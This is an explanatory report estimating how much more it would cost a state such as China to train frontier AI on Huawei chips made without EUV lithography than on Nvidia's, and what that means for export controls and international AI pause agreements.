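# What extra cost a state would tolerate to train frontier AI on inferior chips

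## What does it mean for a state to pay extra for training on inferior chips?

Developers train the most capable AI models on tens of thousands of specialised chips at once, and a handful of countries control the machines and factories that make the best of those chips. The United States has used that position against China since 2018, when it began urging the Netherlands to withhold the most advanced chipmaking equipment. In October 2022 it moved to restrict AI chips as well, and Japan and the Netherlands soon adopted similar controls on chipmaking tools (AI Frontiers, *How US Export Controls Have (and Haven't) Curbed Chinese AI*, 2025). A state that loses access to the best chips can still train large models on inferior ones, but the same computation costs more, and the question is whether the higher cost would stop it.

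"The coalition" means the states that control the chip supply chain and restrict access to it. A "holdout state" is one outside their agreement that keeps training frontier AI. China is the main case because it has the motive and its own chip industry.

### Training runs and training programmes

A large AI model consists of billions or trillions of adjustable numbers, called parameters. In a training run, the developer feeds the model trillions of tokens (fragments of text), and the chips repeatedly calculate how the parameters should change. The size of the run is the total number of arithmetic operations, or FLOP. The largest known run by mid-2026 was that of Grok 4, from Elon Musk's company xAI, at about 5×10²⁶ FLOP, according to Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI computing. Epoch AI also finds that the computation used to train frontier language models has grown roughly fivefold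 a year since 2020, so the amount needed to count as "frontier" keeps rising. The term also has no sharp boundary. Some Western commentators call Kimi K3, a Chinese model, frontier-class, but *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims* (Cunningham, 2026) estimates that its main training run took only 2.4×10²⁵ FLOP, about a twentieth of Grok 4's.

A training programme includes the final run that produces the released model, as well as experiments, failed runs and post-training (later tuning of the model). *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) compared three companies and found that final runs took about 10% of research computing spending at OpenAI, and 12% and 23% at the Chinese firms Z.ai and MiniMax. A state starting from behind might skip some experiments by copying what works elsewhere, though with only three companies Denain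 and Wu could not confirm that followers do this. Even if they do, an estimate for the final run alone understates what a state has to pay.

### Why some chips are inferior

The relevant chips are AI accelerators, such as Nvidia's B300 and Huawei's Ascend 950, which are built for the arithmetic of training and running AI models. Inside each package, logic dies (the pieces of silicon that calculate) sit close to memory that supplies them with data. The best accelerators use high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which manufacturers make by stacking memory dies.

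The number of transistors that fit on a logic die depends on the process node, a generation of chip manufacturing named in nanometres. Nodes with smaller numbers have denser and more efficient transistors. TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes Nvidia's chips, fits about 224 million transistors into a square millimetre on the process it uses for Nvidia's newest generation. SMIC, the Chinese company that makes Huawei's chips, fits about 113 million on its best process in mass production, according to Epoch AI.

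Much of that gap comes from lithography, the printing of circuit patterns onto a silicon wafer with light. Extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines use light with a wavelength of 13.5 nm and print the finest features in one exposure. Only the Dutch company ASML sells them, at $150 million to $400 million each, and the Dutch government has barred their export to China since 2019 (Fedasiuk and Torres, *The Lithography Loophole*, 2026). Older deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines use 193 nm light, a wavelength too long to print those features in one exposure.

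Chipmakers get round this with multi-patterning. They split the pattern for one layer into two or more sparser patterns and print them in turn, with the lines of one falling in the gaps of another. A 7 nm chip goes through more than 80 lithography steps, and a factory without EUV has to double or quadruple the dozen or so most critical ones. It is at no disadvantage on the rest, because factories with EUV also use DUV machines for those. Even on TSMC's 3 nm chips, EUV prints only a handful of layers, according to Tom's Hardware's *ASML's roadmap for chipmaking lithography tools examined*. SMIC was selling 7 nm chips in 2022 despite having no EUV machines.

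The drawback is that extra passes slow production and lower the yield, the share of manufactured chips that work, because each pass can introduce defects. The factory pays for the whole wafer regardless of how many chips work, so halving the yield doubles the cost of each working chip. The extra exposures themselves may add less cost than expected, since DUV machines are cheaper to maintain and use less energy than EUV machines. According to SemiWiki, an industry site, double patterning with DUV is much cheaper than a single EUV exposure.

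### More chips in place of better ones

Training can be split across many chips, so a state can make up for much of their lower quality by using more of them. The think tank CNAS bases its case for tighter controls on this point. Its *The Export Control Loophole Fueling China's Chip Production* (2025) argues that China can narrow its computing gap by deploying less advanced chips at scale, and that the extra electricity is a minor obstacle because China adds power plants so quickly.

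Analysts compare such mixed stocks of hardware in H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 chips (a 2022 model) that would match a stock's computing power on paper. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* estimates that Huawei's data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia, which runs on older Ascend chips, has a capacity of about 81,000 H100-equivalents and a capital cost of $6.4 billion.

No chip reaches its theoretical speed in training. Utilisation, the share of that speed that does useful training work, falls whenever chips wait for data from one another, and spreading a run over more and weaker chips adds to the waiting. Such a run can still succeed. The Chinese delivery company Meituan reports training LongCat 2.0, a model with 1.6 trillion parameters, on more than 50,000 domestic accelerators by dividing the work across the cluster in six different ways. Cunningham considers the account technically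 feasible and estimates that the final run took about 33 days, assuming 30% utilisation. Huawei has reported that level for a much smaller cluster, but Meituan has not published its own figure. LongCat 2.0 performs below the leading systems.

### The cost multiple and the extra bill

The formula that Denain and Wu use to turn a run into dollars needs only four inputs:

cost = FLOP ÷ (chip's peak FLOP per second × utilisation × 3,600) × price per chip-hour

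A training run of Grok 4's size would need about 470 million chip-hours on H100-class chips at 30% utilisation, and would cost about $940 million at $2 per chip-hour. That is somewhat high, since Poleg's *The price of the frontier* puts the most expensive run to date in the hundreds of millions of dollars, but $1 billion is a convenient round figure and near where the trend is heading.

The cost multiple is the cost of a training run on inferior chips divided by the cost of the same run on the best chips. The extra bill is the difference between the two costs. If a run costs $1 billion on the best chips and the multiple is 3, the holdout state pays $3 billion, and the extra bill is $2 billion. Estimates of the multiple commonly fall between two and five.

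A weaker chip does not necessarily mean a high multiple, because it may also be cheaper. When Huawei's Ascend 910B came out in 2022, it had roughly a third of the H100's speed at roughly a third of its price, according to *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* (Blablová and Rahman, 2025). Those figures alone give a multiple of 1. If poorer software and slower connections meant that the Huawei chip did useful work for only half as much of the time as the H100, the multiple would be 2 at the same prices. Blablová and Rahman also note that low yields leave Chinese chipmakers dependent on state support. Where a subsidy lowers a chip's price, the state is still paying part of the extra cost, so a multiple calculated from the price alone is too low.

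### Price, quantity and time

The multiple describes the price of the computation. People often confuse this with how many chips a state can get, however much it pays, or with how long the training takes.

A government that can afford to spend $3 billion on accelerators may still be unable to find enough of them to buy. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will produce less than 4% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026, mainly because of a shortage of high-bandwidth memory (HBM). In a 2024 interview quoted by AI Frontiers, Liang Wenfeng, the founder of the Chinese developer DeepSeek, said, "Money has never been the problem for us". He said the problem was the ban on shipments of advanced chips.

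A developer can use fewer chips by training for longer, up to a point. Cunningham calculates that a training run of Kimi K3's size would take 81,000 of Huawei's Ascend 950DT chips 30 days, or 27,000 of them 90 days. Both come to 2.43 million chip-days, so the computation costs about the same. By the same arithmetic, 9,000 chips would take nine months.

Nine months is also roughly the longest training run worth planning, because algorithms and hardware improve so quickly that a developer planning a longer one would do better to wait and start with the improved versions. Epoch AI puts the limit at 8.6 months, with a range of about 6 to 14. A state that cannot finish its run in that time needs more chips or a smaller model, and a bigger budget will not help it this year if the chips do not exist.

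### What a firm will pay and what a state will pay

Fedasiuk and Torres observe that printing advanced AI chips on DUV machines would make no commercial sense for TSMC or Samsung, yet SMIC and Huawei have been willing to absorb the cost. Commentators cited by Asia Times called SMIC's 5 nm effort more a political project than a commercially feasible one. A firm has to recover its costs from customers, who will go elsewhere if a rival sells the same computation for a third of the price. A state can value things no customer pays for, such as military advantage or freedom from a supplier that might cut it off, so it may tolerate a cost multiple that would bankrupt a company. The Lowy Institute says more generally that money may be less of a barrier when the political stakes are high.

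However, firms do most of the training in China, and they make commercial decisions. According to Cunningham, DeepSeek and Moonshot, the developer of Kimi K3, still appear to reserve Nvidia hardware for their most important runs. This is good evidence that the penalty is real, but we can't infer much from it about what Beijing would pay if no Nvidia chips were available.

State money also buys less computing than the sum suggests when chips sit idle. AI Frontiers cites media reports that up to 80% of China's AI chips may have been unused in 2025. It raises the possibility that state-owned firms had bought chips for political reasons, but concedes that the evidence for this is weak. Idle chips raise the cost of each useful FLOP, and a comparison of chip prices doesn't include that increase.

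### Export controls and pause agreements

A rich and determined state can defeat export controls with money if they work mainly by raising the price of computation, but not if they work by limiting its quantity, at least until the state builds more chip factories. Analysts differ on how much the restrictions achieve. Blablová and Rahman judged in July 2025 that the added costs would leave China at a substantial disadvantage for at least the rest of the decade. A year later, Cunningham concluded that restrictions slow Chinese developers and raise their costs, but increasingly affect how they build models more than whether they can. These judgements are compatible, because a state can still train frontier AI while at a disadvantage.

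An export control may succeed by only slowing a rival, but a single state that carries on can undo an agreement to pause training. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) propose a coalition led by the United States and China, and argue that a halt must extend to all countries. Without global enforcement, they expect the next closest actor to catch up within a couple of years. Their draft prohibits training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP, one five-hundredth of the compute used to train Grok 4. With the same inputs as before, a run of that size costs about $2 million on good chips. Even if training on inferior chips cost 30 times as much, the $60 million bill would deter hardly any government. Enforcing a limit that low requires controlling the chips themselves, so the draft forbids clusters of more than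 16 H100-equivalents outside monitored facilities.

The extra cost of training on inferior chips matters more under a looser limit. In *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, Finke (2026) imagines a cap near what a single large American data centre contributes to a current frontier run. A non-signatory has acquired enough chips to reach that cap and is starting to build. He recommends letting signatories withdraw on four months' notice, about as long as the fastest such construction has taken so far, so that they can stay ahead. Anything that makes the non-signatory's project slower or more expensive makes it easier for signatories to stay ahead. It also gives the non-signatory a reason to sign. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) argues that states would join a non-proliferation regime partly to keep their access to advanced chips.

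Finke and Scher and colleagues both place China inside the coalition, which would leave only holdouts with far weaker chip industries or none. Under current politics, China would be outside it. In November 2026 the United States and nine partners, including Japan, South Korea and Britain, signed a declaration on securing AI supply chains that seeks to reduce their dependence on China. As the Chinese outlet 观察者网 notes in *美国联合9国签署AI供应链安全宣言，欧盟准备跟进* (2026), the declaration creates no binding joint export controls. Two months earlier, the American and Chinese presidents had agreed at a summit on a channel for handling AI incidents, but the summit produced no major breakthroughs, as Wu reported in *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026).

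## How much more does training cost on chips made without EUV?

At 2026 prices, a training run on Huawei's best chips costs roughly two to five times as much as the same run on Nvidia's. Estimates vary mostly because analysts compare different things. A wafer from SMIC costs perhaps 50% more than one from TSMC, a Huawei chip does less arithmetic per dollar than an Nvidia chip, and a large Huawei cluster loses more of its theoretical speed to waiting and breakdowns. The lack of EUV directly raises the cost of the wafer, but wafer cost explains little of the overall difference.

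### Wafers and yield

Fedasiuk and Torres say SMIC's 5 nm process costs 40–50% more than TSMC's equivalent, with yields as low as 20%. Both figures are less firm than they look, because both come from a March 2025 item on a hardware news site. Wccftech, another hardware news site, attributed similar figures (a price up to 50% higher and a yield one-third of TSMC's) to the brokerage Kiwoom Securities, citing an online tipster.

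The 40–50% premium is at least a year older than that. Tom's Hardware's *China chipmaker SMIC on track to produce sanctions-busting 5nm processors for Huawei* reports that three people connected to Chinese chip designers described it to the Financial Times in February 2024. The premium was on SMIC's prices for 5 nm and 7 nm products, and SMIC had not yet finished developing its 5 nm process. Later writers presented this price premium as an estimate of cost.

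The 20% yield figure for 5 nm has no clear source. Bloomberg reported a yield of about 20% for the largest dies of Cambricon, another Chinese chip designer, but SMIC makes those dies on its 7 nm process, as Tom's Hardware's *Cambricon targets 500,000 AI chips in 2026* explains.

It is also unclear whether the price premium already includes the low yield. A Kiwoom analyst quoted by SemiWiki expected SMIC's 5 nm price to be 50% higher than TSMC's because of the low yield. If that premium already covers the defects, a working die costs about 1.5 times as much as TSMC's. If it applies to each wafer and the buyer also bears the cost of defects, a yield one-third of TSMC's triples that to 4.5 times. Chip engineers told Asia Times that 5 nm chips made with DUV can cost several times as much as those made with EUV, which fits the higher figure better.

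These are still the latest figures for a single process. However, SMIC said it would raise wafer prices in the third quarter of 2026 as demand for AI-related chips surged, according to Global Times' *Chinese chip giant SMIC's Q2 net profit jumps nearly 262%* (2026). Its prices therefore depend on demand as well as manufacturing cost.

Published yields for SMIC range from 15% to 50%, and die size accounts for much of the disagreement. If defects fall evenly across a wafer, the share of dies that escape them is

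yield = e^(−defects per cm² × die area in cm²)

so yield falls exponentially as dies get larger. Epoch AI gives an example in which 70% of Huawei's 137 mm² phone chips work. The same density of defects would leave only 12% of 800 mm² dies working. By the same formula, about 18% of 665 mm² dies would work, and 35% of 400 mm² dies.

Those two sizes matter because Huawei's Ascend 910C uses a pair of 665 mm² dies, while the newer Ascend 950 uses a pair of about 400 mm². Epoch AI thinks Huawei shrank the dies to protect its yield. In *Can China Make 5nm Chips?*, Lapedus quotes the consultant Sam Wang, who estimates yields of 25% to 46% for three Huawei chips of different sizes on a 7 nm-class process, and 15% to 36% on a 5 nm-class one. Yield estimates for the same factory can therefore differ because they are for dies of different sizes.

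In *Is SMIC N+3’s Metal Pitch Smaller than Intel 18A’s?*, STEEL Team, Ahmad and Wagner (2026) took apart a Huawei phone chip made on N+3, SMIC's most advanced process. They found it slightly denser than TSMC's N6, an improved 7 nm process that uses some EUV. To reach that density, SMIC prints the finest wiring layer with quadruple patterning, while TSMC needs only double patterning. They conclude that N+3 costs more than N6. Fedasiuk and Torres estimate that Chinese factories need 1.5 to 2 times as many scanner hours per wafer as TSMC.

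### Why expensive wafers add little to the price of a chip

A working die that costs 4.5 times as much raises the cost of making an accelerator by a much smaller factor, because logic dies are a small part of that cost. Epoch AI's *NVIDIA’s B200 costs around $6,400 to produce, with memory accounting for half* attributes $2,900 of the cost of Nvidia's 2024 flagship to high-bandwidth memory, $1,100 to advanced packaging, and less than 15%, or at most $960, to the logic dies.

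If Nvidia had to pay 4.5 times as much for those dies, the B200 would cost up to $9,800 to make, about 1.5 times the current $6,400. A gross margin of 80% implies a selling price near $32,000, so the increase of up to $3,400 is only about a tenth of the price.

Lack of access to EUV raises the cost of training mainly by limiting how much arithmetic each chip can do. A buyer needs more Huawei chips for the same training run, and has to pay for memory, packaging and network connections for each one.

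### What a dollar buys

Chips can do arithmetic in several number formats. FP16 stores each number in 16 bits, FP8 in eight and FP4 in four. Shorter formats are less precise but faster, so a chip's top speed depends on the format.

Epoch AI compares Nvidia's B300, at roughly $40,000, with Huawei's Ascend 950DT, at an assumed $20,000. In FP4, the B300 reaches 13.5 petaFLOP per second (a petaFLOP is 10¹⁵ operations) and the 950DT reaches 2. The B300 does 6.75 times as much arithmetic for twice the price, or about 3.4 times as much per dollar. Its memory bandwidth is 8 terabytes per second and the 950DT's is 4, so both chips provide the same bandwidth per dollar.

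Liang Wenfeng, DeepSeek's founder, gave investors a different ratio in a private meeting whose transcript leaked in July 2026. He reportedly said that DeepSeek's allocation of about 16,000 Huawei accelerators was equivalent to about 4,000 of Nvidia's B-series chips. Cunningham checked this four-to-one ratio against the hardware and found it reasonable for inference (running a finished model). He estimates that a GB300, the version of the B300 sold in Nvidia's large rack systems, does about three times the work of Huawei's 950DT in inference and eight to ten times as much in training.

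Dividing each performance ratio by the price ratio of two gives the cost multiple:

| What is compared | Nvidia's advantage per chip | Divided by price ratio | Cost multiple |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memory bandwidth (Epoch AI) | 8 ÷ 4 = 2 | 2 ÷ 2 | 1.0 |
| Delivered inference (Cunningham) | 2.9 to 3.3 | 2.9 to 3.3 ÷ 2 | 1.5 to 1.7 |
| Liang's planning ratio | 4 | 4 ÷ 2 | 2.0 |
| Arithmetic in equivalent formats (Cunningham) | about 5 | 5 ÷ 2 | 2.5 |
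| Arithmetic in FP4 (Epoch AI) | 13.5 ÷ 2 = 6.75 | 6.75 ÷ 2 | 3.4 |
| Delivered training (Cunningham) | 8 to 10 | 8 to 10 ÷ 2 | 4 to 5 |

The usual range of two to five corresponds to the rows from Liang's ratio down. The last row is the most relevant to a training run but also the least certain. Huawei scheduled the 950DT for the fourth quarter of 2026, so Cunningham's training figure comes from a model of the hardware rather than measured runs. The price is also a guess. The training multiple would be 3 to 3.8 if the 950DT sold for $15,000, and 6 to 7.5 if it sold for $30,000.

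### Why the measures disagree

When a model answers a user, the chip must read the model's parameters from memory for each token it generates, so memory bandwidth often limits its speed. Huawei's chips have a lot of memory bandwidth for their price. In training, chips process large batches of text at once and do much more arithmetic for each byte they read, so the speed of the logic dies, where Nvidia leads, matters more.

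Nvidia's lead is largest in the FP4 number format, but DeepSeek trains its models in FP8, so the five-to-one ratio is a better guide to its training than the FP4 figure. McGuire (2025) also told Congress that the best American AI chip was five times better than China's best.

Nearly half of the hardware gap may come from how much silicon each company puts in a package. The B300's Blackwell design has two dies, each close to the maximum printable size of about 850 mm², so its total logic area is roughly twice that of the Ascend 950. Huawei could use larger dies, but more of them would fail.

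The gap grows from five-to-one on paper to eight- or ten-to-one in training. This extra factor of 1.6 to 2 arises when tens of thousands of chips have to work together, and the factors above don't explain it.

### Utilisation and lost time

Cunningham assumes 30% utilisation for Huawei chips. That figure comes from Huawei's own account of training its Pangu Ultra model on about 6,000 Ascend processors, after its engineers had tuned the system. A frontier run would need a cluster many times larger, which would probably lower utilisation. Huawei has also reported cutting daily training failures by 70% and raising utilisation by half, but it gave no starting point for either.

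Utilisation here covers only the time when the run is making progress. A cluster also loses time when a chip fails and the developer has to restart from a saved copy. For Meituan's LongCat run, Cunningham used a range of 40% to 75% for the share of time that was productive.

Cunningham estimates that training a model of Kimi K3's size would take about 49 days on 50,000 of Huawei's 950DT chips, against roughly five days on 50,000 GB300s. At half the price per chip, training on the Huawei chips would cost 4.9 times as much. That figure assumes a Huawei cluster that runs fairly well. His full range for the cluster is 33 to 146 days, depending on utilisation and failures, so the multiple could be anywhere from 3.3 to almost 15.

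The five-day estimate for Nvidia may also be too optimistic, because it requires each GB300 to average about 44% of its peak FP16 speed in useful work. At 30%, the run would take a little over seven days and the multiple would fall to 3.3.

Tests on single chips suggest that much of Huawei's problem lies outside the chip. Blablová and Rahman report that DeepSeek measured the Ascend 910C at about 60% of an H100's performance, which they take to mean that the 910C reached 80% of its theoretical speed. The H100 reaches 70–75% of its own theoretical speed in basic matrix multiplication, so if DeepSeek meant 60% of what an H100 achieves in practice, the 910C reached 56–60%. That is still about twice the utilisation Huawei reported for Pangu Ultra.

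Huawei tries to make up for weak chips with large networks. Its CloudMatrix 384 joins 384 chips across 16 racks, while Nvidia's NVL72 joins 72 in one. A chip in the Huawei system can send 0.4 terabytes per second to the others, compared with 0.9 in the Nvidia rack. But the speed falls to 0.1 when data leaves the Nvidia rack, so Huawei's larger group has an advantage for work too large for one Nvidia rack. The next Huawei system will connect 8,192 chips, but distant ones will share links that can become congested. Epoch AI thinks such engineering could narrow the gap, but finds too little evidence from real workloads to assume that the engineering closes it completely.

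### Software and porting

Developers write most training code for CUDA, a software platform that Nvidia has refined for more than fifteen years. Huawei's equivalent, CANN, is much younger. Developers complain that it crashes and is poorly documented, according to Blablová and Rahman, and Huawei has sent teams of engineers to customers such as Baidu and Tencent to help them move their code to it.

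Training on chips made without EUV can also fail outright. According to Epoch AI, DeepSeek tried to train its R2 model on Huawei's Ascend chips but could not complete a training run, even with help from Huawei's engineers, and went back to Nvidia. A cost multiple doesn't capture this kind of failure, because the developer paid for the attempt and got no model. Such failures are not inevitable, since Meituan later succeeded in training on domestic chips.

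An estimate in the South China Morning Post puts the penalty for porting at 50% or more in both time and money. A 50% surcharge on every run would raise a cost multiple of 4 to 5 to between 6 and 7.5. But a developer pays most of the cost of porting once. If the ported code serves for five runs of the same size, a 50% surcharge on the first adds 10% to the average cost. Porting matters most for a state in a hurry, because its first attempt takes longest.

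This part of the penalty is also the easiest to reduce without better factories. Huawei has released many CANN components as open source, and the Ascend 950 has new circuitry that supports CUDA's style of programming. The more Chinese developers train on Ascend, the more bugs they will find for Huawei to fix. Epoch AI sees this as a plausible route to competitive software, but judges that CANN is still years behind.

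### Electricity

Older processes also make chips less energy-efficient. According to the specifications in Blablová and Rahman, Huawei's 384-chip CloudMatrix system has a top speed of 289 petaFLOP per second in FP16 and draws 269 kilowatts. An NVL72 rack, with 72 B200s, reaches 162 petaFLOP per second and draws 72 kilowatts. The Huawei system is 1.8 times as fast but draws 3.7 times as much power, so it uses about twice as much energy per operation.

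Those figures cover only the chips. Cunningham estimates that 42 CloudMatrix systems would draw about 23 megawatts, or 550 kilowatts each, so the rest of each system uses about as much power as its chips.

The newer 950DT is much more energy-efficient. Cunningham estimates that in inference it uses about as much energy per token as a GB300. It produces tokens at about a third of the speed, so it must draw about a third of the power. Matching one GB300 in training takes eight to ten 950DTs, so if each draws a third of the power there too, the Huawei run would use about three times as much electricity as a run on GB300s.

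That is a smaller penalty than the one on the chips, so including electricity slightly lowers the overall cost multiple. If power made up a tenth of the cost of a training run on Nvidia chips, a multiple of 4.5 would become 4.35. A government that subsidises electricity can hide even this cost, although someone still has to build the power plants.

### Profit margins and subsidies

The comparison so far uses market prices, and Nvidia's price is mostly profit. A state that buys chips from its own factories at cost doesn't pay that margin, and any profit it pays Huawei stays in the country.

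The published cost breakdown of the B200 allows a rough guess at what a 950DT costs to make. The 950DT contains about half as much logic silicon, which might cost 4.5 times as much per working die, and three-quarters as much memory. If memory costs the same per gigabyte, and packaging and other parts cost the same per chip, the total is about $7,000. China's memory makers are only starting to produce HBM, so their costs are probably higher. If their memory costs three times as much per gigabyte, the total is about $11,000.

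The multiple then depends heavily on whose costs one counts:

| Comparison | Huawei 950DT | Nvidia B300 | Multiple for training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price against price | $20,000 | $40,000 | 4 to 5 |
| Huawei's production cost against Nvidia's price | $7,000 to $11,000 | $40,000 | 1.4 to 2.8 |
| Production cost against production cost | $7,000 to $11,000 | about $8,000 | 7 to 14 |

(The $8,000 for the B300 is the cost of a B200 plus the extra memory.)

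The middle row may be the most relevant to a government deciding whether it can afford a run. The government's realistic alternative would be to buy Nvidia chips at Nvidia's price, and training on domestic chips could cost less than three times as much as that. The bottom row shows how much more labour, material and machinery the country uses for the same result. Nvidia's margin hides much of that disadvantage in the middle row, so if Nvidia cut its prices sharply, the state's multiple there would jump even if nothing had changed in its own factories.

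The low production costs exclude chip design, software, servers, and whatever the state spends on new factories and does not recover through SMIC's wafer prices. Any subsidy that lowers those prices would also put the true production cost of the 950DT above $7,000 to $11,000.

### Older estimates

*AI Chips*, a 2020 paper from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), was much more pessimistic. It argued that using older AI chips made overall costs and delays at least ten times greater than with the best ones, so staying at the frontier without the best chips was virtually impossible.

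CSET attributed the penalty for older chips to their energy use, and its estimates show that manufacturing was not the reason. It estimated that a TSMC wafer cost $16,988 at 5 nm and $9,346 at 7 nm, as TechSpot's *Analysts believe that a single TSMC 5nm wafer costs $17,000* reported. The 5 nm wafer cost 1.8 times as much but yielded about 1.8 times as many chips, because each was smaller, so the cost per chip was almost the same, at $238 for 5 nm and $233 for 7 nm. CSET's factor of ten covers older AI chips in general, not the single step from 5 nm to 7 nm, so it does not contradict a multiple of two to five for chips as recent as Huawei's.

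*Defying Moore*, an article in Communications of the ACM, makes the opposite case, that newer processes help AI much less than people assume. It divides the running time of an AI workload into arithmetic (c), waiting for memory (bw) and other delays (l), and calculates

speedup = 1 ÷ (r_bw/s_bw + r_c/s_c + r_l/s_l)

where each r is a share of the running time and each s is how much faster a newer process makes that part. Moving from 12 nm to 3 nm speeds up the arithmetic more than fourteenfold. But the model assumes that memory gets no faster, and memory takes up about a quarter of the time for language models, so the whole workload runs only 2.9 times as fast. From 7 nm to 3 nm the gain is just 1.45 times. The article also puts the price of a 3 nm wafer at 1.55 times that of a 7 nm one, so a dollar spent on wafers buys about the same performance on either.

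The result depends on the share of training time spent on arithmetic. The article uses 64% for language models, based on BERT, which is small by current standards, and covers only training on a single machine. If arithmetic took 90% of the time and memory the rest, the same equation would give a gain of about 2.3x from 7 nm to 3 nm. The assumption that a chip made on an older process can have equally fast memory also fails for China, which faces controls on HBM as well as lithography.

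Still, the article helps explain why the cost multiple is below ten. Nvidia's advantage over Huawei comes partly from better transistors, but also from larger dies, faster memory and more mature software. Even without EUV, a holdout state with good designers and unrestricted access to memory could do better than Huawei does now.

### Is the multiple growing?

The first two rows of the table below use specifications and prices from Blablová and Rahman, and the last row uses Epoch AI's. Speeds are in gigaFLOP (10⁹ operations) per second per dollar of chip price.

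| Year | Chips compared | Format | Nvidia | Huawei | Multiple on paper |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | H100 and Ascend 910B | FP16 | 22 | 22 | 1.0 |
| 2024 | B200 and Ascend 910C | FP16 | 64 | 29 | 2.2 |
| 2026 | B300 and Ascend 950DT | FP4 | 340 | 100 | 3.4 |

Much of this increase depends on the choice of prices and number formats. The parity in 2022 assumes an H100 price of $44,000, but Epoch AI's data on chip sales uses $25,000 for the H100, $15,000 for the 910B and $20,000 for the 910C. At those prices, the multiple was 1.6 in 2022 and 1.7 in 2024. The rise to 3.4 in 2026 is partly due to the switch to FP4. In equivalent formats, Cunningham's five-to-one ratio gives a multiple of 2.5. The multiple has probably grown since 2022, but more slowly than the table suggests.

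Epoch AI expects Nvidia's lead over Huawei per chip to grow from about 7 times to about 17.5 times in 2027, as Nvidia moves to its Rubin generation. If Nvidia's chips still cost twice as much as Huawei's, FP4 arithmetic would cost almost 9 times as much on Huawei's chips. For that multiple to stay at 3.4, Nvidia would have to charge about $104,000 per chip against Huawei's $20,000. Huawei would also lose its parity on memory, since Rubin has 22 terabytes per second of bandwidth and the 950DT has 4.

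Huawei plans to double the performance of its chips in each of the next two generations. Epoch AI expects SMIC's next manufacturing process to raise transistor density by only about 20%, so most of the gain has to come from making dies larger and putting more of them in each package. Both raise the risk of defects. STEEL Team and colleagues think the next process will take longer to develop than the last one and cost more. Huawei also plans to stack logic dies on top of each other, but it doesn't plan to do this in its AI chips until 2030.

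Nvidia's lead may not keep widening after 2027. For 2028, Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia's Rubin Ultra will be 9 to 18 times as fast as Huawei's Ascend 960 in FP4. If the Nvidia chip still costs twice as much, Huawei's will cost 4.5 to 9 times as much per unit of computing.

The cost of training on Huawei's chips can fall even as it rises relative to the cost on Nvidia's. If Huawei doubles the speed of its chips and keeps the price the same, a training run of a given size costs half as much as before, even if Nvidia's customers save more. Costs therefore fall steadily for a state that only wants to match a model from two years ago, but not for one that wants to stay at the frontier, because frontier runs grow faster than Huawei's chips improve.

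## What would the extra bill be in dollars?

A state that bought Huawei chips for a training run the size of Kimi K3's would spend about $0.8 billion more than it would on Nvidia chips. For the largest runs of 2026, the extra bill is $1 billion to $4 billion if the state already owns the chips and counts only the time they spend on the run, and about $6 billion to $25 billion if it has to buy them first. The extra bill exceeds $100 billion if the state tries to match a gigawatt of Nvidia chips.

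### A run the size of Kimi K3's

Moonshot has not disclosed how much text it trained Kimi K3 on, so Cunningham estimates the size of the run from the model's design. K3 is a mixture-of-experts model, which means that it contains many smaller networks (896 in this case) and sends each token through only a few of them (16). Only 104 billion of its 2.8 trillion parameters are therefore active for any one token. Training takes about six operations per active parameter per token:

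FLOP ≈ 6 × active parameters × training tokens

Cunningham assumes 35 trillion tokens, roughly what Meituan used for LongCat 2.0. The formula then gives 2.2×10²⁵ FLOP, slightly less than his published figure of 2.4×10²⁵. If Moonshot used twice as much text, the run and the extra bill would both be twice as large.

On Cunningham's figures of 49 days for 50,000 Ascend 950DTs and about five for 50,000 GB300s, a developer who was content to wait 49 days would need far fewer GB300s:

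50,000 GB300s × 5 days ÷ 49 days ≈ 5,100 GB300s

At $40,000 each, they would cost about $0.2 billion. The Huawei chips would cost $1.0 billion if they were $20,000 each, as Epoch AI assumes, so the extra bill would be about $0.8 billion.

A state in a hurry has to buy more chips, and its extra bill grows in proportion:

| Deadline | Ascend 950DTs | Cost | GB300s | Cost | Extra bill |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
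| 30 days | 81,000 | $1.6 billion | 8,300 | $0.3 billion | $1.3 billion |
| 49 days | 50,000 | $1.0 billion | 5,100 | $0.2 billion | $0.8 billion |
| 90 days | 27,000 | $0.5 billion | 2,800 | $0.1 billion | $0.4 billion |

The Nvidia figures are fairly reliable. Nvidia reports 1,648 teraFLOP per second (a teraFLOP is 10¹² operations) from each GB300 when 256 of them train a DeepSeek model. At that speed, and with no interruptions, 50,000 GB300s would finish the K3-size run in 3.4 days. Cunningham's figure of five days assumes about two-thirds of that speed, which seems reasonable for a cluster 200 times as large. At the full reported speed, the extra bill would rise only to $0.86 billion, because nearly all of it is the price of the Huawei chips.

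The Huawei estimate is much less certain. Given Cunningham's range of 33 to 146 days, a state would need about 34,000 to 149,000 chips to meet the 49-day deadline, so the extra bill could be from $0.5 billion to $2.8 billion.

All these figures are for chips alone, and a cluster also needs servers, network equipment, a building and a power supply. Epoch AI projects that a new building at Huawei's Horinger site will hold about 76,000 Ascend 950DTs and cost about $5.1 billion, or $67,000 per chip. At that rate, 50,000 chips would cost $3.4 billion installed. The equivalent for the 5,100 GB300s is about $0.4 billion, so the extra bill would be around $3 billion. That is likely too high, because Huawei's chips cost less per watt than Nvidia's, yet Epoch AI's cost per megawatt at Horinger is almost identical to its figure for an American site full of Nvidia chips. Epoch AI probably did not price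 the Huawei equipment separately.

### LongCat 2.0

Meituan has already completed a run about 40% as large on Chinese chips. Its model card for *LongCat-2.0* confirms that it used no conventional GPUs for either training or deployment, but doesn't name the chips or give their number. The figure of 50,000 comes from the company's launch announcement, as reported in The Standard's *China's Meituan says new AI model trained on domestic chips*. Much of what one would need to work out the cost is an outside estimate:

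| | Figure | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 1.6 trillion, about 48 billion active | Meituan |
| Training text | more than 35 trillion tokens | Meituan |
| Chips | more than 50,000 Chinese accelerators | Meituan |
| Restarts from an earlier state | none | Meituan |
| Computation | about 1.0×10²⁵ FLOP | Cunningham's estimate |
| Type of chip | Ascend 910B or similar | Cunningham's inference |
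| Chip time | about 1.7 million chip-days | Cunningham's estimate |
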